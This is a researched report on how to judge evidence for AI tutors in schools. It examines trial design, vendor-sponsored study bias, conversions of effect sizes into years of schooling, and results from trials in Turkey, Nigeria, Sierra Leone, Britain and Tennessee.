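An after-school AI tutoring club gives students a chatbot, but also extra hours of study, an adult in the room and more practice. What a trial of the club measures therefore depends on what the comparison group gets.

| The comparison group gets | The difference shows the effect of |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Extra time, supervision, practice and AI together |
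| The same hours with a teacher and a textbook | AI instead of the textbook |
| The same hours with ordinary practice software | Generative AI instead of the older software |

Suppose AI sessions raise scores by 0.25 SD and the same sessions with a textbook would raise them by 0.15 SD. A trial that compares the AI sessions with no sessions would show a gain of 0.25 SD. A school that already runs a homework club with textbooks would gain only 0.10 SD by adding the AI. A school with no club could reasonably expect 0.25 SD, but it should check what the textbook version would cost before it buys licences.

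Many studies of ChatGPT don't allow this kind of reasoning. A much-cited meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues pooled 62 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.70 SD. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) set out three minimum conditions for interpreting such a result: readers must know exactly what the ChatGPT group did, they must know exactly what the control group did, and the outcome must be a valid measure of learning. They checked some of the pooled experiments and found that only a small minority met all three.

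*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) then audited all 63 comparisons in the set. It checked whether both groups had the same study time, the same practice on tasks like those in the final test, and the same teaching methods, apart from anything only ChatGPT could provide. The check on practice applied only to the 48 comparisons that tested learning directly.

| | Matched | Not matched | Too little information |
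|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice for the test | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Study time | 21 | 4 | 38 |

Only six of the 63 comparisons were clearly matched on everything, and Lawson and colleagues were not especially strict. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, any feedback for the control group counted as a match. In 18 of the 19 cases where the teaching methods differed, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group, for example because students with ChatGPT had help with problems that the others solved alone. Such a study can't distinguish the benefit of ChatGPT from the benefit of getting any help. Lawson and colleagues found much the same in the studies behind the ChatGPT meta-analysis that a journal later retracted. Many of those studies were also in Deng's meta-analysis.

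A study that doesn't fully describe its comparison may still have made a fair one. Of the 27 studies in which students who used ChatGPT did significantly better on an unaided test, one was clearly matched, eleven were not, and fifteen gave too little information to tell. The nine that found no significant difference were no better, since none was clearly matched. Only two well-matched comparisons found a clear difference on an unaided test, one favoring ChatGPT and the other the control group, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

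### With the tool on and with it off

In seven of the 48 comparisons that tested learning, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. The result mainly shows how well ChatGPT translates, not how much the students learned.

Performance with the tool is sometimes the right outcome to measure. A professional translator who will always have the software cares about the quality and speed of the finished work, although self-reported time savings are a poor measure of either. A school usually wants students to learn to do the work themselves, so it needs to know how well they do without the tool.

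*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the maths course. According to Knowledge at Wharton, some students practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group used traditional resources such as textbooks. All three groups then took a test without AI.

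| | Correct answers in practice, compared with control | Score on the unaided test, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives these figures relative to the control group. If the control group averaged 60 on the test, a score 17 percent lower would be about 50.

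A company that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have concluded that one was good and the other excellent. On the test, students who had practiced with the excellent one did no better than students who had practiced without a chatbot, and students who had used the other, GPT Base, did worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that they did worse because they had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

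The comparison is fair because the control group practised too. But the Turkish study covers only four sessions at one school with a 2023 model, so it can't show that AI tutors in general are useless or harmful. Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates free use of AI for a single study session and found higher scores on an unaided test, so even unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning. The Turkish result is still strong evidence that students can do better work with a tool while learning less.

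Microsoft sells AI tools, but its 2025 review of published studies, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, warns that students who depend too much on chatbots may remember less, and that general-purpose chatbots used without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. It adds that the paper doesn't settle how common this is or how much learning is lost.

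### Too early to tell

Students may work harder for a few weeks because a tool is new. *ChatGPT in the classroom*, a blog post about Deng's meta-analysis, mentions this novelty effect as one reason to be cautious about the results. Distinguishing novelty from a lasting benefit takes a trial longer than three weeks, such as one that runs for a year and reports use and test scores each term.

Gains can also fade after students stop using a tool. In the meta-analysis of tutoring software, the average effect was 0.46 SD on tests given straight after the programme and 0.16 SD on tests at the end of the school year. The two averages come from different studies, not from the same students tested twice. End-of-year tests are also more likely to be standardised, so part of the drop may reflect the difference between developer-made and independent tests. Still, a quiz taken in the last session is weak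 evidence that students will do better at the end of the year.

Measuring early can also understate a benefit. In a pilot in Nigeria, the first sessions had little or no effect, partly because students struggled to create accounts and navigate the chatbot.

### Six weeks in Benin City

That pilot produced one of the best-known claims about AI and learning, that six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot was worth up to two years of school. World Bank researchers, not a vendor, ran it with money from the Mastercard Foundation. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

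In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, stayed after school twice a week at nine public schools in Benin City. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, or 18 hours in total. Students worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum. A teacher supplied an opening prompt, designed to make Copilot tutor students and not just give answers, then walked round to keep them on task.

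About half of the eligible students volunteered, and a lottery divided the volunteers into 657 who were offered the sessions and 671 who were not. Those who were not offered them simply continued with normal lessons. The results, which count everyone offered the sessions who took the final tests, were:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whole test written for the study | 0.31 SD |
| English questions | 0.24 SD (0.23 in the paper's summary) |
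| Questions about AI | 0.31 SD |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 SD |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 SD |

The headline 0.31 includes knowledge of AI, which only one group had spent six weeks using. English was the main aim, so the 0.24 for English is a better summary. The most useful figure is the 0.21 from the schools' own exam, because the researchers did not write it and it covered much more than the twelve sessions. This is only slightly lower than the result on the study's English questions, so the gain in English is not just the product of a favourable test. Evans and Yuan's *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* found a median effect about half as large, 0.10 SD, for randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries.

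The comparison is a bigger problem. One group got 18 extra hours of supervised English and the other got none, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Copilot. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers was the sole cause, because human tutoring has very little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these sessions averaged 30 students. They credit the combination of chatbot, prompts and teacher guidance. That is plausible, but an hour of guided practice in pairs is different from a lecture to 30 students, and a control group that did the same practice on paper would have shown how much the chatbot added. They recommend that future trials add groups to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of extra teaching time.

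Many students also missed the final test. About 64 percent of those offered the sessions took it, compared with 50 percent of the others. If the missing students differed between the groups, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this could have distorted the result, and the effect stayed positive and statistically significant throughout the range they calculated.

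They also recalculated the 0.31 SD effect, leaving out one school at a time. Without Idia College, the largest school, it fell to 0.16 SD. They attribute this to the loss of a third of the sample, but a smaller sample only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't explain why it would halve. The effect at Idia College was probably much larger than elsewhere (about 0.6 SD, by rough arithmetic), and a ministry planning a national programme would want to know why.

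De Simone and colleagues think their estimates of the programme's benefit are conservative because some control students got into the sessions when teachers didn't want to turn them away, and others may have learned from friends who attended. Power cuts and internet failures also interrupted the work.

### How a third of a standard deviation became two years

The conversion into years of schooling is a single division:

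years of schooling = effect in SD ÷ SD gained in a normal school year

The paper's figures imply that a Nigerian student normally gains about 0.16 SD in a year. Dividing 0.24 by 0.16 gives the 1.5 years announced for English, and dividing 0.31 by 0.16 gives roughly the 2 years announced for the whole test.

The answer depends as much on how little students normally learn as on how much the programme taught them. The next table converts the same 0.24 SD using the American test norms from the start of the report.

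| Students | Normal gain in a school year | 0.24 SD in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, as implied by the pilot's paper | 0.16 SD | 1.5 |
| US grade 2 maths | 0.94 SD | 0.3 |
| US grade 5 maths | 0.56 SD | 0.4 |
| US grade 8 maths | 0.35 SD | 0.7 |
| US grade 10 reading | 0.056 SD | 4.3 |

If Nigerian schools got worse and students learned half as much in a year, the same six-week programme would be worth three years.

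Dividing the effect by a yearly gain also mixes two kinds of measurement. The effect comes from a test matched to recent sessions. Students took that test only once, at the end, so nobody knows how much they would normally improve on it in a year, and the yearly gain must come from another source. The comparison hardly makes sense for the questions about AI, since two more years of ordinary English lessons would not teach students about Copilot.

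The pilot covered a few topics in one subject, while a year of school covers every subject, so a gain of "two years" does not mean that participants could now join a class two years ahead. The gain is much easier to picture as a change in class rank. On the schools' own exam, 0.21 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 58th, which is a good result for 18 hours.

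Converting the effect to years also hides uncertainty. The standard error of the English effect was 0.07 SD, so the 95 percent interval for "1.5 years" runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 years, even if the yearly gain used in the conversion is exact. The result depends even more on how long the effect lasts. De Simone and colleagues also convert the effect to years of high-quality schooling, and get 0.3 years if it lasts one year and 0.9 if it lasts for the three years of school the students had left. They had no follow-up data to choose between these estimates.

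The weakness of the method is clearest in a forecast for a longer programme. Each extra session attended was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD, and De Simone and colleagues scale this up to forecast a gain of 2.2 SD for a full school year with perfect attendance, or 1.2 SD if students attend half the time. At the same conversion rate, those gains would equal about 14 and 8 years of schooling, which no after-school club achieves. Either the gains would level off, as Mindspark's did, or the conversion doesn't work for gains of that size, and probably both are true.

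### The case for converting anyway

De Simone and colleagues convert standard deviations into years of schooling because few officials know what a standard deviation is. A finance ministry choosing between textbooks, teacher training and chatbots can then compare them all by years of schooling per dollar. The pilot cost about $48 per student, which works out at 3.2 years per $100, more than many comparable programmes achieve. De Simone and colleagues advise readers to treat such figures as a ranking, not exact quantities, because each study rests on different assumptions.

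That advice is sensible, but it is lost when a headline reports only the number. Their estimate that benefits were 161 to 260 times the costs takes the conversion further. It assumes that the gain in English raises wages by 14 percent, based on data from Kenya, and that the increase lasts through a 40-year working life. A gain measured over six weeks, with no follow-up test, is weak evidence that wages would stay higher for that long.

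Even the ranking may be unreliable. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluations of primary-school programmes in low- and middle-income countries report reading gains. In data from 197 studies, one extra word read per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 SD, and one more correct answer on a researcher-made reading test to between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. The languages and grades differed, but a word per minute can't plausibly matter almost twenty times as much in one place as in another.

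Much of the variation comes from the spread of scores, which may also have inflated the effects of small tutoring programmes. Where most children can't read at all, their scores cluster at zero and the standard deviation is small, so even a gain of a few words becomes a large standardised effect. When Rossiter and colleagues ranked programmes by words gained instead of standard deviations, the order changed. Conversions into years of schooling start from the standardised effect, so they keep any distortion in it and can add more.

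Rossiter and colleagues would keep standardised effects, but they ask researchers to also publish the raw effect, in words read or questions answered, and the distribution of scores used for the standard deviation. Only 23 percent of the papers they examined gave both kinds of effect. They also want benchmarks for each language, so that a reader can see how many more children reached a useful level of reading.

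A raw number also needs explanation, since "two more correct answers" means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. But an official who reads the questions can decide whether those answers matter. For the Nigerian pilot, that would mean publishing how many more English questions the average student got right and printing a few of the questions beside the result.

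## How far can a vendor's own evaluation be trusted?

Unlike the World Bank's test of Copilot in Nigeria, many evaluations come from the company that makes the tool or from researchers it pays. In American education and in medicine, such studies tend to report better results than independent ones.

### The developer effect in school programmes

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, sorted evaluations in the What Works Clearinghouse by who ran or paid for them. For the same programme, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average as independent studies did. At that ratio, a programme that raises scores by 0.10 SD in independent studies would raise them by 0.17 SD in the developer's own.

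The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described a 2019 draft of Wolf's work, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programmes. Effects were 70 percent larger in the developer studies. A study counted as the developer's even if the company had hired outside researchers to do it. The gap remained after Wolf allowed for other features that go with large effects, such as tutoring instead of whole-class teaching, younger students and small samples.

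Wolf and colleagues tested whether developers' studies report larger gains because companies that pay for research make better products. They compared developers' studies with independent studies of the same programmes. In the draft of their paper, which had 18 such programmes, the developers' studies found gains about 80 percent larger for the same product. According to the abstract of the final paper, reprinted in Best Evidence's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), the products developers evaluated "were not simply more effective".

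The product was the same in this comparison, but its delivery may have differed. A developer that trains every teacher and visits every school may really produce larger gains, and its study would then be accurate for schools that get the same support.

The ratio of 1.7 is an average for studies that government reviewers had screened for quality. A case study on a seller's website hasn't been screened this way, so its result may need to be adjusted down further. Buyers also can't always tell which studies need adjusting. Wolf often had to contact the researchers to find out who had paid for a study.

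### Drugs and medical devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 of the other studies found that a product worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64 in 100 sponsored studies did. These ratios compare how often studies were favourable, so they are not comparable with Wolf's 1.7, which concerns the size of the effect.

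Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks of trial quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether they lost track of patients. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. An ordinary quality checklist would therefore not show a buyer why sponsored results are more favourable. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of the products they most expect to succeed.

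In sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the results less often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal experiments on statins, a type of cholesterol drug. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits on average, yet 18 of the 19 reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance, but it is still sensible to read the results table before the summary.

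Sponsored trials still tend to favour the sponsor's product when their protocols are published. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Full protocols were published for 92 percent of the 303 trials funded only by industry, against 72 percent of the rest, and 92 percent of the industry-only trials favoured the sponsor's product. Among trials funded jointly by industry and others, 80 percent did. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these shares are too high for sponsored trials in general. Only one of the 303 industry-only trials had already shared its data.

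### Where the extra benefit comes from

A developer can choose not to publish a disappointing study. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do this more than independent researchers, whose funders usually expect a report whatever the result. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she suspects developers "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Jacob, in *A Framework for Learning from Null Results*, also expects developers to be more eager to publish their successes.

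Leaving failed studies unpublished could by itself produce a ratio of 1.7. In the earlier example of a tutor with a true effect of 0.10 SD, the significant positive results from studies with 500 students per group averaged 0.17 SD. A developer that published only those results would reach Wolf's ratio without altering any data.

Companies can also choose favourable sites, because their usage records show which customers use the product well. All five schools in the LearnLM trial already set aside an hour a week for Eedi's platform. That made a seven-week trial practical, but a school new to Eedi would first have to train its teachers and fit the platform into the timetable.

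A vendor also chooses what to compare its tutor with. Comparing it with a rival product is a much harder test than comparing it with no help at all. Eedi (2025) used the harder test in a randomised trial with 2,901 students aged 11 and 12. It reported that students who used Eedi made two months more progress than students on other leading platforms.

The choice of outcome matters even when the researchers report every outcome, because a headline has room for only one. The LearnLM trial had three main outcomes:

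| Students who answered correctly | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 91.2% | 93.0% | 1.8 points |
| Any later question on the topic | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.5 points |
| The first question on the next topic | 60.7% | 66.2% | 5.5 points |

The paper's opening summary gives the 5.5 points. The third outcome is arguably the most important of the three, because it measures whether students can apply what they learned to something new. But a vendor can make that kind of argument for almost any outcome once it has seen the results, so a dated plan that names the main outcome is very useful.

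Small samples and tests made by the researchers also inflate results. In an analysis of 645 education studies, Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin found that each was associated with effects about twice as large. Multiplying these factors together would overstate the inflation, because the same studies often have both features.

### Leaving out the students who barely used it

A vendor can make a useless tool look good by counting only the students who used it enough. Suppose a lottery offers a tutor to 100 of 200 students. In each group of 100, 20 diligent students would average 72 on the test without any tutor and the other 80 would average 62, so each group would average 64. Only the diligent students use the tutor for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and the others don't benefit from it.

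| Comparison | Tutor that does nothing | Tutor that adds 2 points for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered it, minus everyone not offered it | 64 − 64 = 0 | 64.4 − 64 = 0.4 |
| Regular users, minus everyone not offered it | 72 − 64 = 8 | 74 − 64 = 10 |

With a standard deviation of 16 points, the useless tutor appears to have an effect of 0.50 SD. The company can truthfully say that it ran a randomised trial, but it undid the randomisation by dropping 80 students from one group and keeping their counterparts in the other. For the second tutor, dividing the 0.4 points in the top row by the 20 percent of students who used it gives the correct effect of 2 points.

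Some studies drop students from the programme group. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan described one that dropped struggling students who didn't finish, while the comparison group kept its weak readers. Wolf found a developer study that excluded some students after a lottery had assigned them to the programme group.

Vendors of educational software usually report an effect "for students who used the program as recommended". Holt's article in Education Next lists such effects for Khan Academy (0.26 standard deviations, or SD), i-Ready (0.22 SD), DreamBox (0.20 SD) and IXL (0.14 SD). According to the article, only 4.7 percent of students used Khan Academy as recommended, and the share is about as low for the other products. If Khan Academy's figure were correct for those students and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.26 × 0.047 = 0.012 SD.

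Holt compares this with a drug that 95 of 100 patients don't take as prescribed, and he doesn't think the vendors are necessarily to blame. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use came more from teachers and schools than from students' preferences. But sometimes the product puts students off. Stacy Marple, a researcher who has observed several of these programs in class, saw one that deducted points when students watched a video explanation, so few of them watched. A vendor that excludes light users from its average also excludes the students its design discouraged.

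Eedi's announcement of its 2,901-student trial has the same weakness. Eedi reported that gains doubled from two months to four among students who used the platform for 10 to 15 minutes a week. The two-month figure is safer, because some of the extra gain would have come without Eedi if those students or their teachers chose to practise more.

### What only the maker can do

For many new tools the vendor's study is the only one, so a buyer who ignored vendor studies would often have no evidence. The maker can also run experiments that outsiders can't. In the LearnLM trial, the platform could randomly assign students to a human tutor or the supervised model for each session. It also recorded all 3,617 messages that the model drafted. Reviewers found five factual errors among them and nothing harmful, which a test score wouldn't show.

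Speed is another advantage of vendor evaluations. Lessons in Google's Sierra Leone trial started in October 2025, and the results were out by May 2026. Even during the nine-week trial, the students moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro. If an independent trial takes three years to fund, run and publish, the product it tested may no longer exist.

A company can make sure its product is delivered well, as an efficacy trial requires, and leave the measurement to others. If it registers the trial in advance, has outsiders write and score the test, and reports results for everyone who was randomly assigned, the result can be sound regardless of who paid. Google's trials have moved closer to that standard over time.

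| | UK, 2025 | Sierra Leone, 2025 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 165 | 1,763 | 1,525 |
| Who leads or reports the research | Google and Eedi | Google and Fab AI | Eedi Labs |
| Main test | Questions on Eedi's platform | Written and scored by Oxford MeasurEd | STAR Maths, from Renaissance |
| Registered in advance | No registration described in its methods | Yes | Yes |

### Google's trials in Britain

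Eedi and Google controlled nearly every part of the first British trial. Eedi's platform supplied the questions and recorded the answers, and staff of the two companies wrote the paper. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the ethical review as independent, but a Google DeepMind committee carried it out. This matters little for the result, because an ethics committee protects participants and doesn't verify findings, but it shows how loosely people can use the word "independent".

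The paper is fairly careful. It describes the trial as exploratory and calls for longer studies in which each student gets one kind of help throughout and takes an external test. Eedi was less careful in its announcement, which it headed with the claim that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms human only support", even though the interval for that comparison includes a small disadvantage.

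The second British trial follows most of the paper's advice. Its public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), is dated 9 April 2026, four days before the tutoring was due to begin. The registration specifies the main outcome, a standardised test from another company. Each student spends a whole term in one of four groups: Eedi's ordinary written help, human tutors, or one of two versions of the supervised AI tutor. The plan was for about 1,200 students, and Eedi's *Launched* reports that 1,525 started, in ten schools.

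Eedi Labs designed the trial mainly to compare the two AI versions. With the planned sample size, the trial had a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between them. The group with human tutors is smaller, so by the same assumptions the chance of detecting a difference of that size between AI and human tutors is below 50 percent. A finding of "no significant difference" from human tutors would therefore not show that the AI is as good.

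Registration also lets anyone notice if the results never appear. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger trial of Eedi planned for the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 students and the same external test.

### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM Team and the educational technology organisation Fab AI, reports a trial in 12 state-supported schools. A lottery chose half of the maths classes in grades 7 and 8 to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini app, in two of their four weekly lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and their teachers introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups had received the same training.

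The division of labour was much better than in the first British trial. Laterite led the data collection, and another firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The Gates Foundation and Google's philanthropic arm supported the work. But Google led the collaboration and one of its staff led the writing of the report, so this is still a vendor evaluation.

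Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher (interval 0.027 to 0.488), which would be large on Kraft's scale. This is the effect of being offered the tool, measured among the 1,423 students who took both tests. The estimate is adjusted for starting scores, which is sensible because the Gemini classes started 0.17 SD behind. Without the adjustment, it is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant.

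Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered the design of *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* more than two weeks before the lessons began, including the number of classes and the main outcome. But the public can't see the analysis plan in the registry, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had always planned to use the adjusted estimate as the main one. The researchers acknowledge two departures from the plan. They dropped separate results for five areas of maths because the test had too few questions on each, and they changed how they compared the two grades.

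In grade 8, the Gemini classes were about 0.35 SD ahead. In grade 7, they were 0.08 SD behind, a small but statistically significant difference. The study had only 16 grade 7 classes, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it gives a ministry no reason to expect a gain in grade 7. The difference between grades appears only in an appendix table. In the main text, the researchers do report that students who started out stronger gained more, which they call the opposite of what they want.

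### How much Gemini did the students use?

Attendance records show that 69 percent of students in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours. This surprised the researchers, because voluntary use of such tools is often around 5 percent. But teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini in scheduled lessons, so students didn't have to volunteer, and each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. A school can reach 69 percent with that support, but one that just hands out accounts should expect far less.

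Some classes used Gemini "for several hours more per week than we requested". The request was for an hour and a half a week, and the timetable had only three hours of maths. Some classes may therefore have had extra lessons, so part of the gain could come from additional study time.

The report also gives two estimates of what 12 hours achieves. One is 0.380 SD, for students who completed at least 12 hours. The other is 0.016 SD per hour, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The first attributes the whole gain to the students who reached the threshold, as though 11 hours did nothing, and many of them went well past 12 hours. The second assumes that every hour helps equally. Both estimates use the lottery properly, unlike the "as recommended" figures from American software, but a seller who quotes 0.380 SD as the result of 12 hours is probably claiming too much.

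Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* converts the average effect into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This conversion has the same problems as the one for the Nigerian pilot. At the same conversion rates, the confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.2 years.

Outsiders can check much of this in the appendix, but they can't rerun the analysis. According to the trial's updated entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), there is no public data, no restricted data available on request and no analysis code. The entry also reports that dropout was unrelated to students' group, but in the report's tables 93.3 percent of the Gemini group took the final test, compared with 90.7 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference. A gap that small is unlikely to have changed the result much.

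The Sierra Leone trial is still much better evidence than most vendors offer, and it makes a real benefit in grade 8 likely. It is the first of a series planned in several countries, and Google has said it will publish a report on each trial as the series proceeds. If reports on disappointing trials appear as promptly as this one did, readers will have good reason to trust the series.

### Waymo's crash rate

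Some vendor results are so large that a moderate bias could not produce them. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has published its own analyses showing that its cars have roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Trips were not randomly assigned to Waymo's cars or human drivers, so the result depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads, traffic and weather.

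An 80 percent reduction means that Waymo's cars had 20 injury crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers. If the comparison put the human crash rate at twice its true level, the cars would have had 20 crashes for every 50 expected, still a 60 percent reduction. The estimated human rate would have to be about five times the true rate for the advantage to disappear. Unlike an answer typed into a learning app, an injury crash also tends to leave records outside the company, such as police reports and insurance claims.

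The same reasoning is much less reassuring for most learning tools. Dividing the Sierra Leone effect by Wolf's 1.7 would give 0.15 SD, which is still worthwhile, but the lower end of its interval would be under 0.02 SD. Waymo's figure is also an average for the places and conditions in which its cars have driven, so it is a weaker guide to a new city or to roads they have rarely used.

### Which kinds of independence matter

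The most important protection is that someone other than the vendor can publish the result, or that the vendor publicly committed to publishing it before the result was known. Otherwise, the buyer sees only the best studies, even if each one was measured perfectly. A buyer can ask the vendor for a list of every trial it has started and compare that list with the registries.

The next thing to look for is a count of everyone who entered the lottery and how many in each group missed the final test. The vendor can report this at no cost, and it exposes the trick that made a useless tutor appear to raise scores by 0.50 SD. An outside test matters almost as much, preferably with scorers who don't know which students had the tool. Access to the data would let critics find errors nobody anticipated, but such access is rare even in medicine, so its absence is a weaker warning sign than a missing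 registration.

Other signs of independence are weaker evidence than they seem. Eedi calls its 2,901-student trial independent because an outside organisation, WhatWorked Education, conducted it. But Eedi's website says the company "commissioned" a large randomised trial to get independent proof, and if this is the same trial, Wolf and colleagues would class it as a developer study. An outside evaluator helps only if its contract lets it choose the analysis and publish a bad result. Readers also can't rely much on preregistration if the analysis plan stays private, or on randomisation if the company then drops the students who didn't log in.

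Who funds a study still matters after all these checks, because Cochrane found more favourable results in sponsored studies that looked just as sound as the others. But independent funding doesn't guarantee a reliable claim either. The World Bank doesn't sell chatbots, yet its researchers' six-week pilot became famous for the claim that it produced two years of learning.

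## What have larger trials of AI tutors found?

In his 2024 book *Brave New Words*, Khan Academy founder Salman Khan predicted that AI would give every student an affordable personal tutor. Bailey and Warner disagreed in *AI Tutors* about whether he was right, but schools were already signing up. The number of school students using Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, rose from 40,000 to 700,000 in one year, according to K-12 Dive.

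The early experiments were encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-designed class, based on a test straight after the lesson. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports that among 334 university students studying for an exam, those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher. Both trials were short. In trials published in 2026, ordinary students had an AI tutor for a semester or longer, and the results were much less impressive.

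### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, give students who are behind in maths an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of roughly four to eight. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) used a lottery in each of 18 schools to pick one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which coaches students but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other practice software. Khan says his organisation did not help design or run the trial.

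The outcome was the MAP Growth maths test. The intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of being assigned to the programme, per school year | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 95 percent interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Implied effect of attending all year | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.09 SD |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, a medium effect on Kraft's scale. The results look better in the second year, perhaps because students practised for 10.8 hours that year and 5.7 in the first, but the difference in results could easily be chance.

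Students leave these sessions once their scores improve. Oreopoulos and Low kept the leavers in their averages, because dropping them would have removed the programme's successes. By the last term, about 40 percent of the sample no longer attended. Khan emphasised an effect of 0.14 SD, which comes from dividing the second-year effect (0.084 SD) by the share of the year that students were enrolled (0.61). This calculation assumes that leavers kept none of the benefit, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.27 SD.

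The evidence that the programme works at all is decent but not overwhelming. The gain per term is statistically significant by the usual calculation, but falls just short of significance under a method better suited to a trial with only 53 randomly assigned grades. MAP scores also determine which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice may suit that test particularly well. Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's state maths test as an equally important outcome, partly to check this, but those results are still to come.

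The programme costs about $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, which typically produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD. But the $15 covers only the licence, because the district already staffed the sessions. The trial's registration (Oreopoulos 2026, *AI-Powered Tutoring*) also describes plans for mandatory teacher training and a project manager to organise school visits. If a district buys the licence without that support, its students may practise less, as students in Rajasthan did for a few months after the state cut Mindspark's lab staff.

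### How rarely students asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low could see every message that 563 students sent to Khanmigo while working on exercises in the second year. Of these students, 96 percent tried it, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days. Even in sessions that included a mistake, the median student sent a message only 17 percent of the time.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
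|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes or raps | 9.3% |

The students sent an average of about 168 messages each over the year, and only about 24 of those, or one in seven, contained a question or any reasoning. That count may slightly understate how much the students were thinking. A tutor that keeps asking questions will get many short answers, and some students surely thought before giving them.

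In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its chat window opened by itself soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in use. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in throughout practice, but the redesign came too late to be included in this trial. Khan told Chalkbeat that the findings highlight "how much motivation matters".

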